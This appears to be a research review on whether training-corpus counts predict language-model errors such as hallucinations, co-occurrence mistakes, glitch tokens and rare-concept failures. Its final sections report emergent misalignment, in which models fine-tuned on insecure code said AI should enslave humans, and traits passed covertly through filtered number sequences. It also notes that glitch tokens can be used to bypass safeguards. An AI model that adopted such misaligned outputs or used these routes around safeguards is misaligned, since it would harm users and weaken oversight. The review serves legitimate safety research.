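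Corpus counts for the words in the question predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.6 on the two closed-book datasets, but had no measurable predictive value on CoQA. The answer's log-probability predicted errors better than any count on all three datasets. This comparison is slightly unfair because the question counts are available before the model answers, while the log-probability is available only afterwards.

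Counts could still be useful if they caught errors that the log-probability missed. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small decision trees, which classify each answer using up to three yes-or-no questions. Half the answers in each test were hallucinations, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | One cutoff on log-probability | Tree with log-probability | Tree with counts added |
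|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The 14-point gain on NQ-Open is much less impressive than it looks. The tree without counts did worse than a simple cutoff on the same log-probability, which scored 64.2%. Compared with that fairer baseline, the gain is 8.5 points, and some of it could come from the log-probability of the question, which the trees with counts also received. The test sets were probably tiny too. The published NQ-Open averages fit five sets of 33 questions each, which would make 8.5 points about three questions per set. When the researchers retrained the trees on 200 resampled versions of the training data, only 6% of the test questions got the same prediction every time, even with counts included.

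The evidence for the counts is somewhat better under a more lenient grading rule, which accepted partial overlap with the right answer. On NQ-Open, the spread between runs was smaller, and a simple cutoff on log-probability was right only 50.9% of the time, while the tree with counts reached 61.0%. Counts therefore seem to add some information when the model's own confidence is uninformative, though the predictions are still far from reliable.

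Some of the detected errors had little to do with missing knowledge. The models sometimes copied the prompt's format and wrote only "Q:" instead of an answer, an error any developer could filter out without a trillion-token index. Zhang and colleagues show a tree that isolated many of these cases because "Q:" always has the same score. Its score was based on how often one token follows another in the corpus, and this type of score did not improve accuracy on NQ-Open at the same tree depth. Ordinary counts could detect "Q:" in the same way, but the paper doesn't show how much of the gain from using counts came from detecting it.

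These were also fairly weak models from 2023 that had not been trained to follow instructions. A stronger model would make fewer errors of this kind, and its confidence might be either more or less informative.

### Signals available before an answer

Some model-side signals are available before the model generates any text, which makes them more direct alternatives to counts. When a model is unsure of a fact, its answers tend to differ in meaning if it is asked repeatedly, but sampling many answers to every question takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small "student" model that learns to predict the spread of meanings from the question alone. If the student predicts a wide spread, the system can treat the question as risky.

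The student recovered much of the information that sampling provides, and sometimes did better than a limited number of samples. It was weaker on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where differences in meaning are a less suitable measure of uncertainty. On a dataset it hadn't trained on, its average AUROC was only 0.04 to 0.05 lower than that of students trained on that dataset. This is a more demanding test than fitting a line and scoring it on the same facts.

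Researchers can also train a probe, a simple statistical model that takes a language model's hidden state as input. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a test of such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. Just before the model answered a multiple-choice question, the probe explained 58% of the variation in its calibrated confidence, but predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the calibrated confidence itself. When applied at the end of the question, before the model had read the options, the probe explained almost none of the variation in confidence.

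The scores of 0.59 and 0.62 are close to the 0.6 for counts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but the models and questions differed too much to conclude that the signals are equally good. The Gemma result shows that a probe can predict a model's confidence much better than its errors.

### Do the two kinds of signal measure the same thing?

A probe may predict a model's errors well using only information that is already in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains how this can happen when a benchmark combines easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model gets the old ones right and the new ones wrong, so a probe can score highly just by recognising that a question mentions 2025. The paper's benchmark, ConfabQA, therefore includes questions about obscure facts from before the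 cutoff, which the model often gets wrong even though the facts were probably in its training corpus.

Even with such questions, a probe might rely on the question's year, subject area, length or keywords, which a program could read without access to the model. The paper therefore trains a classifier on these features alone and credits the probe only with the margin by which it beats that classifier. According to the paper, most research on probes leaves out this check. Entity frequency would be a sensible feature to add, since a probe might otherwise get credit for detecting that a subject is famous.

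*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared models' confidence with predictions from outside classifiers. Researchers asked models 20 times whether they could answer a question correctly, and used the share of "yes" replies as a measure of confidence. They trained the classifiers on text such as the question and the model's reasoning about its confidence. On three of six benchmarks, covering law, mathematics and general knowledge, an outside classifier predicted correctness at least as well as the model's own confidence. The model's confidence was clearly the better predictor in one case, GPT-4o on the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD. Much of what looks like a model's knowledge of itself may therefore be information about how hard the question is. This narrows the supposed advantage of signals from the model itself, although these classifiers didn't use corpus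 counts.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites a finding by Kang and colleagues that entities more common in pretraining tend to have hidden states with larger norms, meaning that the vectors representing them inside the model have greater magnitude. A probe could use these norms to estimate how familiar an entity is, much as a corpus count does.

The same paper shows that a model can be familiar with a subject and still answer questions about it incorrectly. It sorts answers from Llama 3 8B into correct ones, errors that draw on what the model has learned about the subject, such as giving the city where a scientist worked as her birthplace, and errors that don't. The paper uses Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often each subject appears in the corpus.

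| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Errors that draw on knowledge of the subject | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Popularity predicts errors very well in the least popular group, where 95% of answers are wrong. In the most popular group, always predicting a correct answer would be right only 52% of the time. About three in ten of the errors in that group draw on real knowledge of the subject, and the paper finds that popularity often can't distinguish them from correct answers. Probes are likely to struggle with the same errors because the model's internal states, according to the paper's subtitle, "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness".

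Combining the two kinds of signal would help most if counts identified the errors that a model makes confidently and consistently. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested whether a subject's popularity could predict these errors on PopQA, a benchmark of questions about entities of varying popularity. The AUROC was 0.41, slightly worse than guessing, and reversing the score would raise it to only 0.59.

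## When does a high count mislead?

A high count misleads when a wrong answer is even more common, or when the model has learned the fact in a form it can't use. Most of the forecasts described so far are based on how often the corpus mentions the subject or the correct fact, and neither count measures how common the alternatives are.

### Wrong answers that often accompany the subject

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour the answer that appears most often with the subject. In their invented example, 246 documents mention both Canada and Toronto but only 19 mention both Canada and Ottawa, so a model that relied on co-occurrence would name Toronto as the capital.

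One study tested GPT-J and three smaller GPT-Neo models on 41 types of facts, and counted how many documents in The Pile named each subject together with each candidate answer. In the easiest version of the test, the model chose only among answers that were correct for some fact of the same type, such as all the birthplaces in the dataset. A rule that always picked the candidate with the highest co-occurrence count got about 60% of these facts right, and GPT-J did no better.

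In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer had a higher count than the right one. This share was 15% when the right answer appeared in most of the subject's documents, and 95% when it appeared in about 1% of them. Part of that rise is expected, because almost any wrong answer is more common than a very rare right one. A more informative result is that, even in the rarest group, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average, while a random guess would rarely appear so often. GPT-J may partly have favoured names that are common everywhere, such as London, a bias that mutual information would correct for.

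Fine-tuning the models on similar facts raised their overall accuracy, but they remained worse at facts with low co-occurrence, even ones included in the fine-tuning data. Kang and Choi also removed the facts with the highest co-occurrence from that data. This helped GPT-J memorise the rare facts that remained but made little difference on new ones.

These results are correlations. A year earlier, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, had tried to estimate the causal effect without retraining any large models. They studied 32 masked language models, such as BERT, which fill in a blank in a sentence. For each subject, they compared the two objects that shared the most sentences with it. The test sentences covered both the true relation and others that suit the same type of object. For example, one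 sentence described the browser Safari as a product of some company, and another said it "was sold to" one.

After adjusting for the size of the counts, they estimated that being the object that appears most often with a subject raises the chance that BERT-base chooses it by 18.5 percentage points. A model that always answered correctly would show an effect of only 0.2 points, so the result doesn't just reflect correct answers being common. The effect was 14 to 20 points for the BERT and ALBERT models but only 6 for a RoBERTa model they trained themselves. It also varied by relation, from under 2 points for birthplaces to about 58 for manufacturers. All these estimates assume that the researchers accounted for everything that affects both the counts and the predictions, which they acknowledge can't be tested.

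Signals from the model also detect this kind of error poorly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the example of a model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city that often appears with his name. For Llama 3 8B, existing detectors separated such errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that didn't draw on knowledge of the subject. Training the model to decline worked for 33% of errors like the Obama example and 82% of errors that didn't draw on such knowledge.

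Comparing the right answer's count with those of its rivals would have warned of these errors, but this requires knowing the right answer, as researchers sometimes do. A live system could count every candidate, and there might be reason for caution when the top counts are close, but the system couldn't tell from the counts which candidate is right. Checking only that the subject and the answer appear together doesn't help, as shown by the wrong-relation errors that Min and colleagues' search system missed.

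### Common facts that suppress related ones

A more common fact about something else can also cause a wrong answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, built a training set in which some questions about an event's location had the answer "Dubai" five times as often as "Istanbul". Models trained on such data tend to answer "Dubai" for the Istanbul event too. The researchers call this overshadowing and argue that it can affect facts that aren't rare if a related fact is much more common.

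They measure it with a relative hallucination rate, R. This is how often the model gives the common answer where the rarer one is correct, divided by how often it gives the common answer where that is correct. They found that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of relative popularity:

R = α log(P / P₀)

P is the number of training examples of the common fact for each example of the rarer one, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Raising the ratio from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much to R as raising it from 5:1 to 50:1. The formula can't hold for every ratio, because at high enough ratios it would put R above the maximum possible rate. The experiments covered ratios from 2:1 to 100:1.

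Two formulas of the same form, each with its own constants, relate R to model size and to relative length. Relative length is the number of tokens in the prompt divided by the number that distinguish the rarer case. The researchers count seven tokens in "A famous singer in North Korea is", and only "singer" rules out a politician, so the relative length is 7. A model they tested completed a similar request with Kim Jong Un. They also asked GPT-4o about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box. It correctly answered that the cat had no chance of being alive when the question was short, but answered 50% when a longer description surrounded the word "dead".

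The researchers fitted the formulas to models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on sequences of random tokens. They then used the formulas to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on invented facts about times, places and other subjects. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, such as predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%. This is a better test than most in this field because it checks the formulas against experiments that weren't used to fit them. However, the researchers wrote the fine-tuning data themselves and knew each ratio exactly.

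They have much less evidence from natural text. They asked OLMo 7B questions with two conditions and counted mentions in its training corpus, Dolma. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, the model named Albert Einstein. In their count, the positive form outnumbered the negated one by 11,365 to 7,265, a ratio of only 1.6. They list five such failures and no successes, so the examples don't show how well the ratio predicts errors. They also say they can't yet measure popularity accurately in a large natural corpus, where the same fact can be worded in countless ways.

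Overshadowing increased with model size, whereas in the experiments on natural text described earlier, larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly. The two findings are compatible because the overshadowing datasets were tiny, with 11,800 sequences in the synthetic one, so even a small model could store every fact. With web-scale text, a larger model's extra capacity probably matters more than its greater tendency to generalise from common cases.

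Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, that errors become more frequent as the imbalance between competing facts grows. In both papers, the ratio between the facts' counts is the useful warning sign. A fact that appears 1,000 times is still at risk if a question in nearly the same words has a different answer that appears 100,000 times.

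### Choosing the better-known name

Some questions name both possible answers. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* examines questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. OLMo 2's corpus mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil 67 million times, but Brazil has about 15 times the area. A model that chose the more frequent name would get this pair wrong.

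A model that knew no country's area could still pick the larger country in about 71% of random pairs by choosing the one mentioned more often. This estimate follows from a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of frequency and area across 215 countries and territories, if both logarithms are roughly normally distributed.

The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on text from OLMo 2's corpus, adding sentences that correctly compared two countries. At each checkpoint, they used three features to predict the model's choice: which country had appeared more often in the training text so far, which came first in the question, and which was larger. They judged each feature's importance by how much worse the predictions became without it.

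When comparison sentences made up 0.1% of the training text, the models went through three phases. They first chose the country mentioned more often, then chose by position in the question, and finally began to choose by area. Models trained with 0.01% or none never reached the third phase, and those trained with 1% skipped the second. The frequency phase peaked at about step 200 in every case.

To test whether uneven frequencies cause the first phase, the researchers selected passages that mentioned every country about equally often. Most countries had about 10,000 mentions, compared with a range of 26 to 165,998 in the ordinary text. The first phase became much weaker, and almost disappeared when the researchers balanced the comparison sentences too. The models also learned to compare areas sooner. This is good evidence that frequency causes the shortcut in small models, although balancing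 the mentions also changed what the passages were about.

The same phases appeared in OLMo 2 models trained only on natural text, but the researchers could not alter that training to test the cause. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 67% of the country questions correctly after 9 billion tokens, but 46% after 101 billion, when it was choosing by position. Neither it nor the 1-billion-parameter model learned to compare areas reliably. The 32-billion-parameter model did, and finished at 84.5% correct.

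The researchers tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of comparison, such as film revenues and birth years, each in two directions. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the most important feature in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Near the end of training, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

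A system could use the ratio between the two names' frequencies to flag the risk of this kind of error before the model answers, because both names are in the question. The ratio wouldn't show whether the more frequent name is the right answer. A developer who has a list of the countries' areas could combine it with the ratio to find pairs like France and Brazil, where the more frequent name is the wrong answer, and test the model on those.

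### Facts the model knows but doesn't apply

A model can also answer wrongly when it has every fact it needs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer "walk", although the car has to be there. The researchers suggest that the link between short distances and walking, which is very common in training text, outweighs the purpose of the trip.

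They express this as a competition between two routes to an answer. If π is the share of the corpus that supports a route, then under their assumptions

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ π(shortcut route) / π(right route)

and a sufficiently common shortcut wins. But one of the assumptions is that, once the model has identified the two candidates, the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative plausibility. That largely assumes the conclusion, because following the rest of the prompt is exactly what the model needs to do. The theorem describes what would happen if a model ignored the decisive detail, and doesn't predict when it will.

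Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question contains a description that fits both scientists, followed by a fact that rules one out. They also asked separately about the facts needed to decide between the two.

| Model, at its lower reasoning setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when it knew both facts | Share of errors made despite knowing both facts |
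|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |

More than half of each model's errors involved facts it could produce when prompted for them directly. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate to 6.2% and DeepSeek's to 10.6%, but barely lowered GPT's and slightly raised Gemini's. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt nearly eliminated the errors. Gemini's error rate may be low partly because it was used to write the questions.

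Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the better-known one, the opposite of what a simple bias toward famous names would produce. GPT-5.2, at its higher reasoning setting, was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% otherwise. One likely reason is that the decisive fact rules out the wrong scientist, and models have learned more about famous people. The measure of fame combined Wikipedia page views, page length and external links.

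Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a scientist and a particular attribute, such as an award or an institution. This is plausible, but they didn't measure corpus frequencies, so they can't show that more common links cause more errors. The relevant count would be how often each scientist appears with that attribute. Predictions based on entity frequency would have been in the wrong direction, and a count of the decisive fact would not have predicted the many errors that occurred even though the model had learned that fact.

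They found similar errors across 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash, with error rates from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Counting names would not help predict these errors, because the competing patterns are about what people usually do.

### Facts learned in only one form

Even without a rival, a model may be able to complete a sentence about a fact but not use the fact in any other way. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. One version of the text stated each fact directly, in ten wordings, and the other only implied it. To teach that Paris is the capital of France, for instance, the second version would say that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and that the capital of France is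 green. Paris then appears with France no more often than London does.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after each kind of training.

| Task | Direct statements | Indirect statements |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question, such as which animal Copperton is famous for | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reverse question, such as which city is famous for its lion | 52.5% | 97.5% |
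| Comparing the animals of two cities | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Combining two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for | 38.8% | 92.5% |

After training on direct statements, the models gave the right word almost the same probability whether the prompt said "is" or "is not". They had mostly learned which words appear together. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 combined two facts correctly only 35% of the time.

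A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", a problem known as the reversal curse from work by Berglund and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues. In experiments by Zhang, Li and Wu, the model answered nearly all the reverse questions after training on indirect statements, which suggests that the form of the training text matters a great deal. But the experiments used only 20 pairs of facts, added by fine-tuning. In pretraining, a well-known fact usually appears in many forms and in both directions, so one-way learning is probably a bigger problem for facts that the corpus always states the same way.

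Co-occurrence counts can't predict this, because they are the same in both directions. They can also make a fact look unlearnable when it isn't, since in the indirect text the right city has no higher count than the wrong ones. It would be more useful to count distinct wordings, or how often the answer comes before the subject. In the experiment with invented biographies described earlier, five versions of each text worked far better than one, which also suggests that variety is worth counting.

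### Falsehoods repeated in the corpus

Sometimes the model reproduces the corpus faithfully and the corpus is wrong. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, attributes such errors to "imitative falsehoods", which models copy from their training text, and to sources that contradict each other. It also mentions outdated facts. If a country has just elected a new president, most pages in the corpus may still name the old one.

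A high count can favor the wrong answer when a misconception is common. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and each page that repeats the mistake adds to the count of Sydney and Australia appearing together. So does each page that corrects it, because the correction names both. A relation-specific count that separated assertions from denials would keep corrections from adding to the count for Sydney, but it still couldn't detect a falsehood that most sources assert. Comparing rival answers might show that sources disagree, but choosing the right answer requires evidence about which sources are reliable, or a reference outside the corpus.

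None of the experiments above measures how many errors come from false statements in the corpus. Kang and Choi used facts from a knowledge base, and Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately trained on consistent data. Their results show that models make errors of association even without being taught falsehoods.

### A worked example

Nokia owns Bell Labs, the American research laboratory, and 1,744 documents in the Pile mention both. Liu and colleagues found that 108 documents was the best cutoff for predicting which English facts OLMo 7B would recall. GPT-J is similar in size to OLMo 7B, and the count for this fact is about 16 times that cutoff, so based on total frequency we would expect GPT-J to answer correctly.

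GPT-J answered that Google owns Bell Labs. Google and Bell Labs appear together in 5,167 documents in the Pile. Some probably describe researchers who moved from one to the other, and some may name Google only in a link. The table shows both forecasts for all five errors that Kang and Choi give as examples.

| Subject of the question | Right answer | GPT-J's answer | Forecast from the 108-document cutoff | Wrong count ÷ right count |
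|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of Bell Labs | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) | Correct | 3.0 |
| Country of Were Ilu | Ethiopia (129) | Israel (254) | Correct | 2.0 |
| Country of origin of *La Promesse* | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) | Wrong | 39.3 |
| Birthplace of Tim Mitchell | Detroit (19) | London (246) | Wrong | 12.9 |
| Place of death of Yutaka Abe | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) | Wrong | 3.1 |

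The cutoff misses the first two errors. Predicting failure whenever a rival has a higher count would catch all five, but Kang and Choi chose these examples to illustrate errors in which a rival was more common. In the other 62% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer did not have the higher count, so comparing the counts would have given no warning.

Google appears with Bell Labs three times as often as Nokia does, so a system that had only the raw counts and didn't already know who owned Bell Labs might accept GPT-J's answer, Google. A count limited to sentences about ownership would probably favour Nokia. When the two counts favour different answers, a model that relies on co-occurrence is at risk of error, and the disagreement can be detected without knowing the right answer.

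## Do counts forecast failures other than wrong facts?

Counts can forecast some failures other than wrong facts, mainly where a model has seen too little of something countable, such as a token or a type of object in photographs. They are of little use for forecasting harmful or deceptive behaviour. More promising methods for that are to have an AI system read the training data, or to run a model on the data before training it on that data.

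### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

A token can be in a model's vocabulary but almost absent from its training corpus. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, often using a smaller collection of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often. If the collection includes a forum where one person posts constantly, that person's username can become a single token. If the training corpus leaves out the forum, the model gets almost no training on that token.

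Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "TheNitrome", an intermediate step in building the token for the username "TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the full name appears, so the fragment is rare even in text where the name is common.

A prompt that contains such a "glitch token" can make a model hallucinate or produce garbled text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to detect these tokens from a model's weights. For each token, the model stores a list of numbers, called an output embedding, which it uses to calculate the probability that the token comes next. Every training step adjusts the embeddings of the tokens that didn't come next, making them less probable. A token that never comes next receives only these adjustments, which are similar for all such tokens, so their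 embeddings end up pointing in nearly the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of a few tokens known to be unused and compare every other token with that average:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

Here e is the token's embedding and u is the average for the unused tokens. A distance near 0 suggests the model has hardly seen the token. Many models also have a separate set of embeddings for reading tokens. For those embeddings, Land and Bartolo use the length, which tends to stay small if the token never appears. They then take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompt the model to repeat each one. They count a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

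They compared these measures with actual training counts for the 2024 version of OLMo 7B and found a strong correlation, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When they ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed. Testing only the most suspicious 2% found 175 of them, whereas testing a random 2% would have found about four.

The method uses the model's weights, but a developer could make much the same forecast before training by tokenizing the corpus and listing the tokens that rarely occur. Comparisons between models support this. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B, whose vocabulary and training text both come from The Pile. OLMo 7B uses the same vocabulary with a different corpus and has more than 170.

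Developers can also reduce the problem when they design the vocabulary. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two vocabularies built from the same corpus that share their first 90%. The one that filled the last 10% with multi-word phrases had far fewer under-trained tokens than the one that filled it with more word fragments. Researchers were still developing repairs for finished models in October 2026, when *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposed splitting the affected text into different tokens. Few users will type these strings by accident, but Land and Bartolo warn that people could use them to get around a model's safeguards.

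### Rare objects in pictures

In models that handle pictures, accuracy is related to counts much as it is for facts. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied ten CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, and 24 models that generate pictures from text. They took 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish", from 27 standard tests and counted them in five training datasets.

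An image-caption pair counted toward a concept only if the caption named the concept and an automatic tagger found it in the image. Captions alone would have been unreliable, because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the image had no concept in common.

Each tenfold increase in the number of examples raised the CLIP models' accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. This held for every dataset and model design the researchers tried. The picture generators showed a similar trend, but the researchers scored them mainly on how attractive their pictures were, which is a poor guide to whether the pictures showed the right thing.

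Models might do better on common concepts only because their training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. To check, Udandarao and colleagues analysed a model trained on a 200-million-picture dataset after the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests had been removed. Accuracy fell substantially but was still higher for more common concepts. Models trained only on artificial pictures and captions showed the same trend. As with facts, however, a count may not predict performance on a single concept, even when the trend across groups of concepts is clear.

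The researchers then used the counts to pick the 290 concepts that were rarest across the datasets, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and collected 130,000 test pictures of them. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these pictures than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 types of object, by up to 20 percentage points. Some of the models were trained on private data, so counts from open datasets appear to carry over to private ones.

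This was a real forecast, although it predicted only that accuracy would be lower, not by how much. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because telling one species of bird from another is probably harder than recognising many of the objects in ImageNet. The gap was smaller for the more capable models.

### Arithmetic and ciphers

In arithmetic, the evidence for a frequency effect is older and has an obvious rival explanation. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested GPT-J and two smaller models on multiplication and addition in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). The first number in each question was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They counted how often each first number appeared in The Pile, then subtracted the models' accuracy on the rarest tenth of those numbers from their accuracy on the most common tenth.

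With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 36% of the multiplication questions correctly, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on questions with common numbers than on those with rare ones. For addition, it answered 88% correctly and the gap was 17 points. On an even easier task, converting decades to years, the gap disappeared once the prompt included enough examples for GPT-J to answer every question correctly.

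Even the rarest numbers appeared millions of times, so they are rare only relative to the others. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. There were about 100 first numbers, so the most frequent tenth is only about ten numbers, probably including 1, 2 and 10. Difficulty can't easily explain every difference, since GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher with 24 than with 23. But Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim, and their results can't separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty.

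*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models, because they learn by predicting text, would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text and when the task is common. One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "hello" into "uryyb", and a shift of 12 turns it into "tqxxa". The two are equally easy to decode by rule, but only the shift of 13 is common on the web. Models did much better with it, and they also decoded ordinary sentences more accurately than improbable ones.

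In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) later tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. They report large improvements, especially on the rare versions of tasks. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%). But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

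o1-preview seemed to handle rare tasks as well as common ones partly because the tests were too easy. When the researchers gave it a harder test, sorting words that all began with "i", it did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer cipher and the rarer acronyms than on the common ones, even though its accuracy was about the same.

These results describe models from 2021 to 2024. Current models are far more capable, and one that can run code can decode any shift cipher with a few lines of Python. Frequency effects were largest where models did poorly. As with common facts, once a model gets nearly everything right, few errors are left for counts to predict, although counts may still help predict how much work the model needs to do.

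### Bias in medical answers

Medical text might teach a model to associate a disease with a particular group of people. The natural statistic is how often the disease and the group appear together, and *Cross-Care* (2024) compares these counts with what models output. A count may be high because researchers have studied the disease more in that group, even if it isn't common there. To tell whether a model is biased, a forecaster would need the actual rates of disease as well as the counts.

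The corpus may not determine which way a model errs. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) tested how readily models would prescribe opioids to different patients. The models had three designs and were trained on either a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens or general web text. Those trained on the healthcare corpus overprescribed for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, among others, and underprescribed for elderly patients. The patterns varied with both the model's design and the corpus, in what the paper calls "often unpredictable ways". Co-occurrence counts don't depend on the model's design, so they can't account for the variation due to design.

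### Why counts miss harmful behaviour

Counting words can reveal some undesirable content in a training corpus. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) infers from the weights of a small Qwen model that clusters of ethically concerning words were common in its training text. But the words in the training text are a poor guide to whether a model will deceive people or give them dangerous advice.

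The clearest demonstration is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no explanation. The fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave violent advice. It gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

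The answers in the dataset consisted only of code, so counting mentions of slavery or violence would have given no warning. Counting security flaws wouldn't have been enough either, because the broad misalignment did not appear when the researchers trained a model on the same flawed code with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. They suggest that the difference comes from the intent the answers imply, since secretly giving someone unsafe code implies malice and supplying it on request doesn't.

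In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and training on them also caused some misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that sequences from a misaligned model can cause misalignment even after a filter removes 34 such numbers. The remaining numbers apparently still carry a signal that a count of known warning signs would miss.

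### Forecasting behaviour from fine-tuning data

Other methods measure how a model responds to the data instead of counting what is in it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes one that uses the model's internal activity. The researchers prompt a model to give responses that show a trait, such as flattery, and responses that don't. The difference in internal activity between the two is the trait's persona vector. They can then run a possible training example through the model and measure its projection, which is how far the resulting activity points along the vector.

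Training on examples with high projections should strengthen the trait. Anthropic tested this prediction on a million real conversations between people and chatbots. Models trained on the examples with the highest projections showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, and those trained on the lowest usually showed less. This held even after another language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. One of the traits was hallucination. Using the method, Anthropic found that examples in which a model answers a vague request tend to encourage hallucination, and counting entities would not identify those examples.

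This requires running the model, so it isn't quite a data-side forecast, but it comes before the training that would cause the problem. Anthropic's experiments used two fairly small models and ranked training datasets, but did not predict how often a trained model would misbehave. It may be possible to obtain the vectors early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B could still steer the finished model's behaviour, though this doesn't show that they can forecast it.

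Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the size of a change as well as its direction. They fine-tuned models on data that looked harmless but pushed them towards a hidden preference, such as a liking for pandas. To forecast the effect, they ran the training examples through the original model and averaged its hidden states. They then added a multiple of that average to the model's hidden states while asking it questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

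| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. A keyword search and asking GPT-4o to judge the data both predicted 0% for all four targets. The new method took a quarter or less of the computing time of the fine-tuning runs it replaced. However, Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result as their forecast. A developer who hadn't yet trained the model wouldn't know which multiple to choose.

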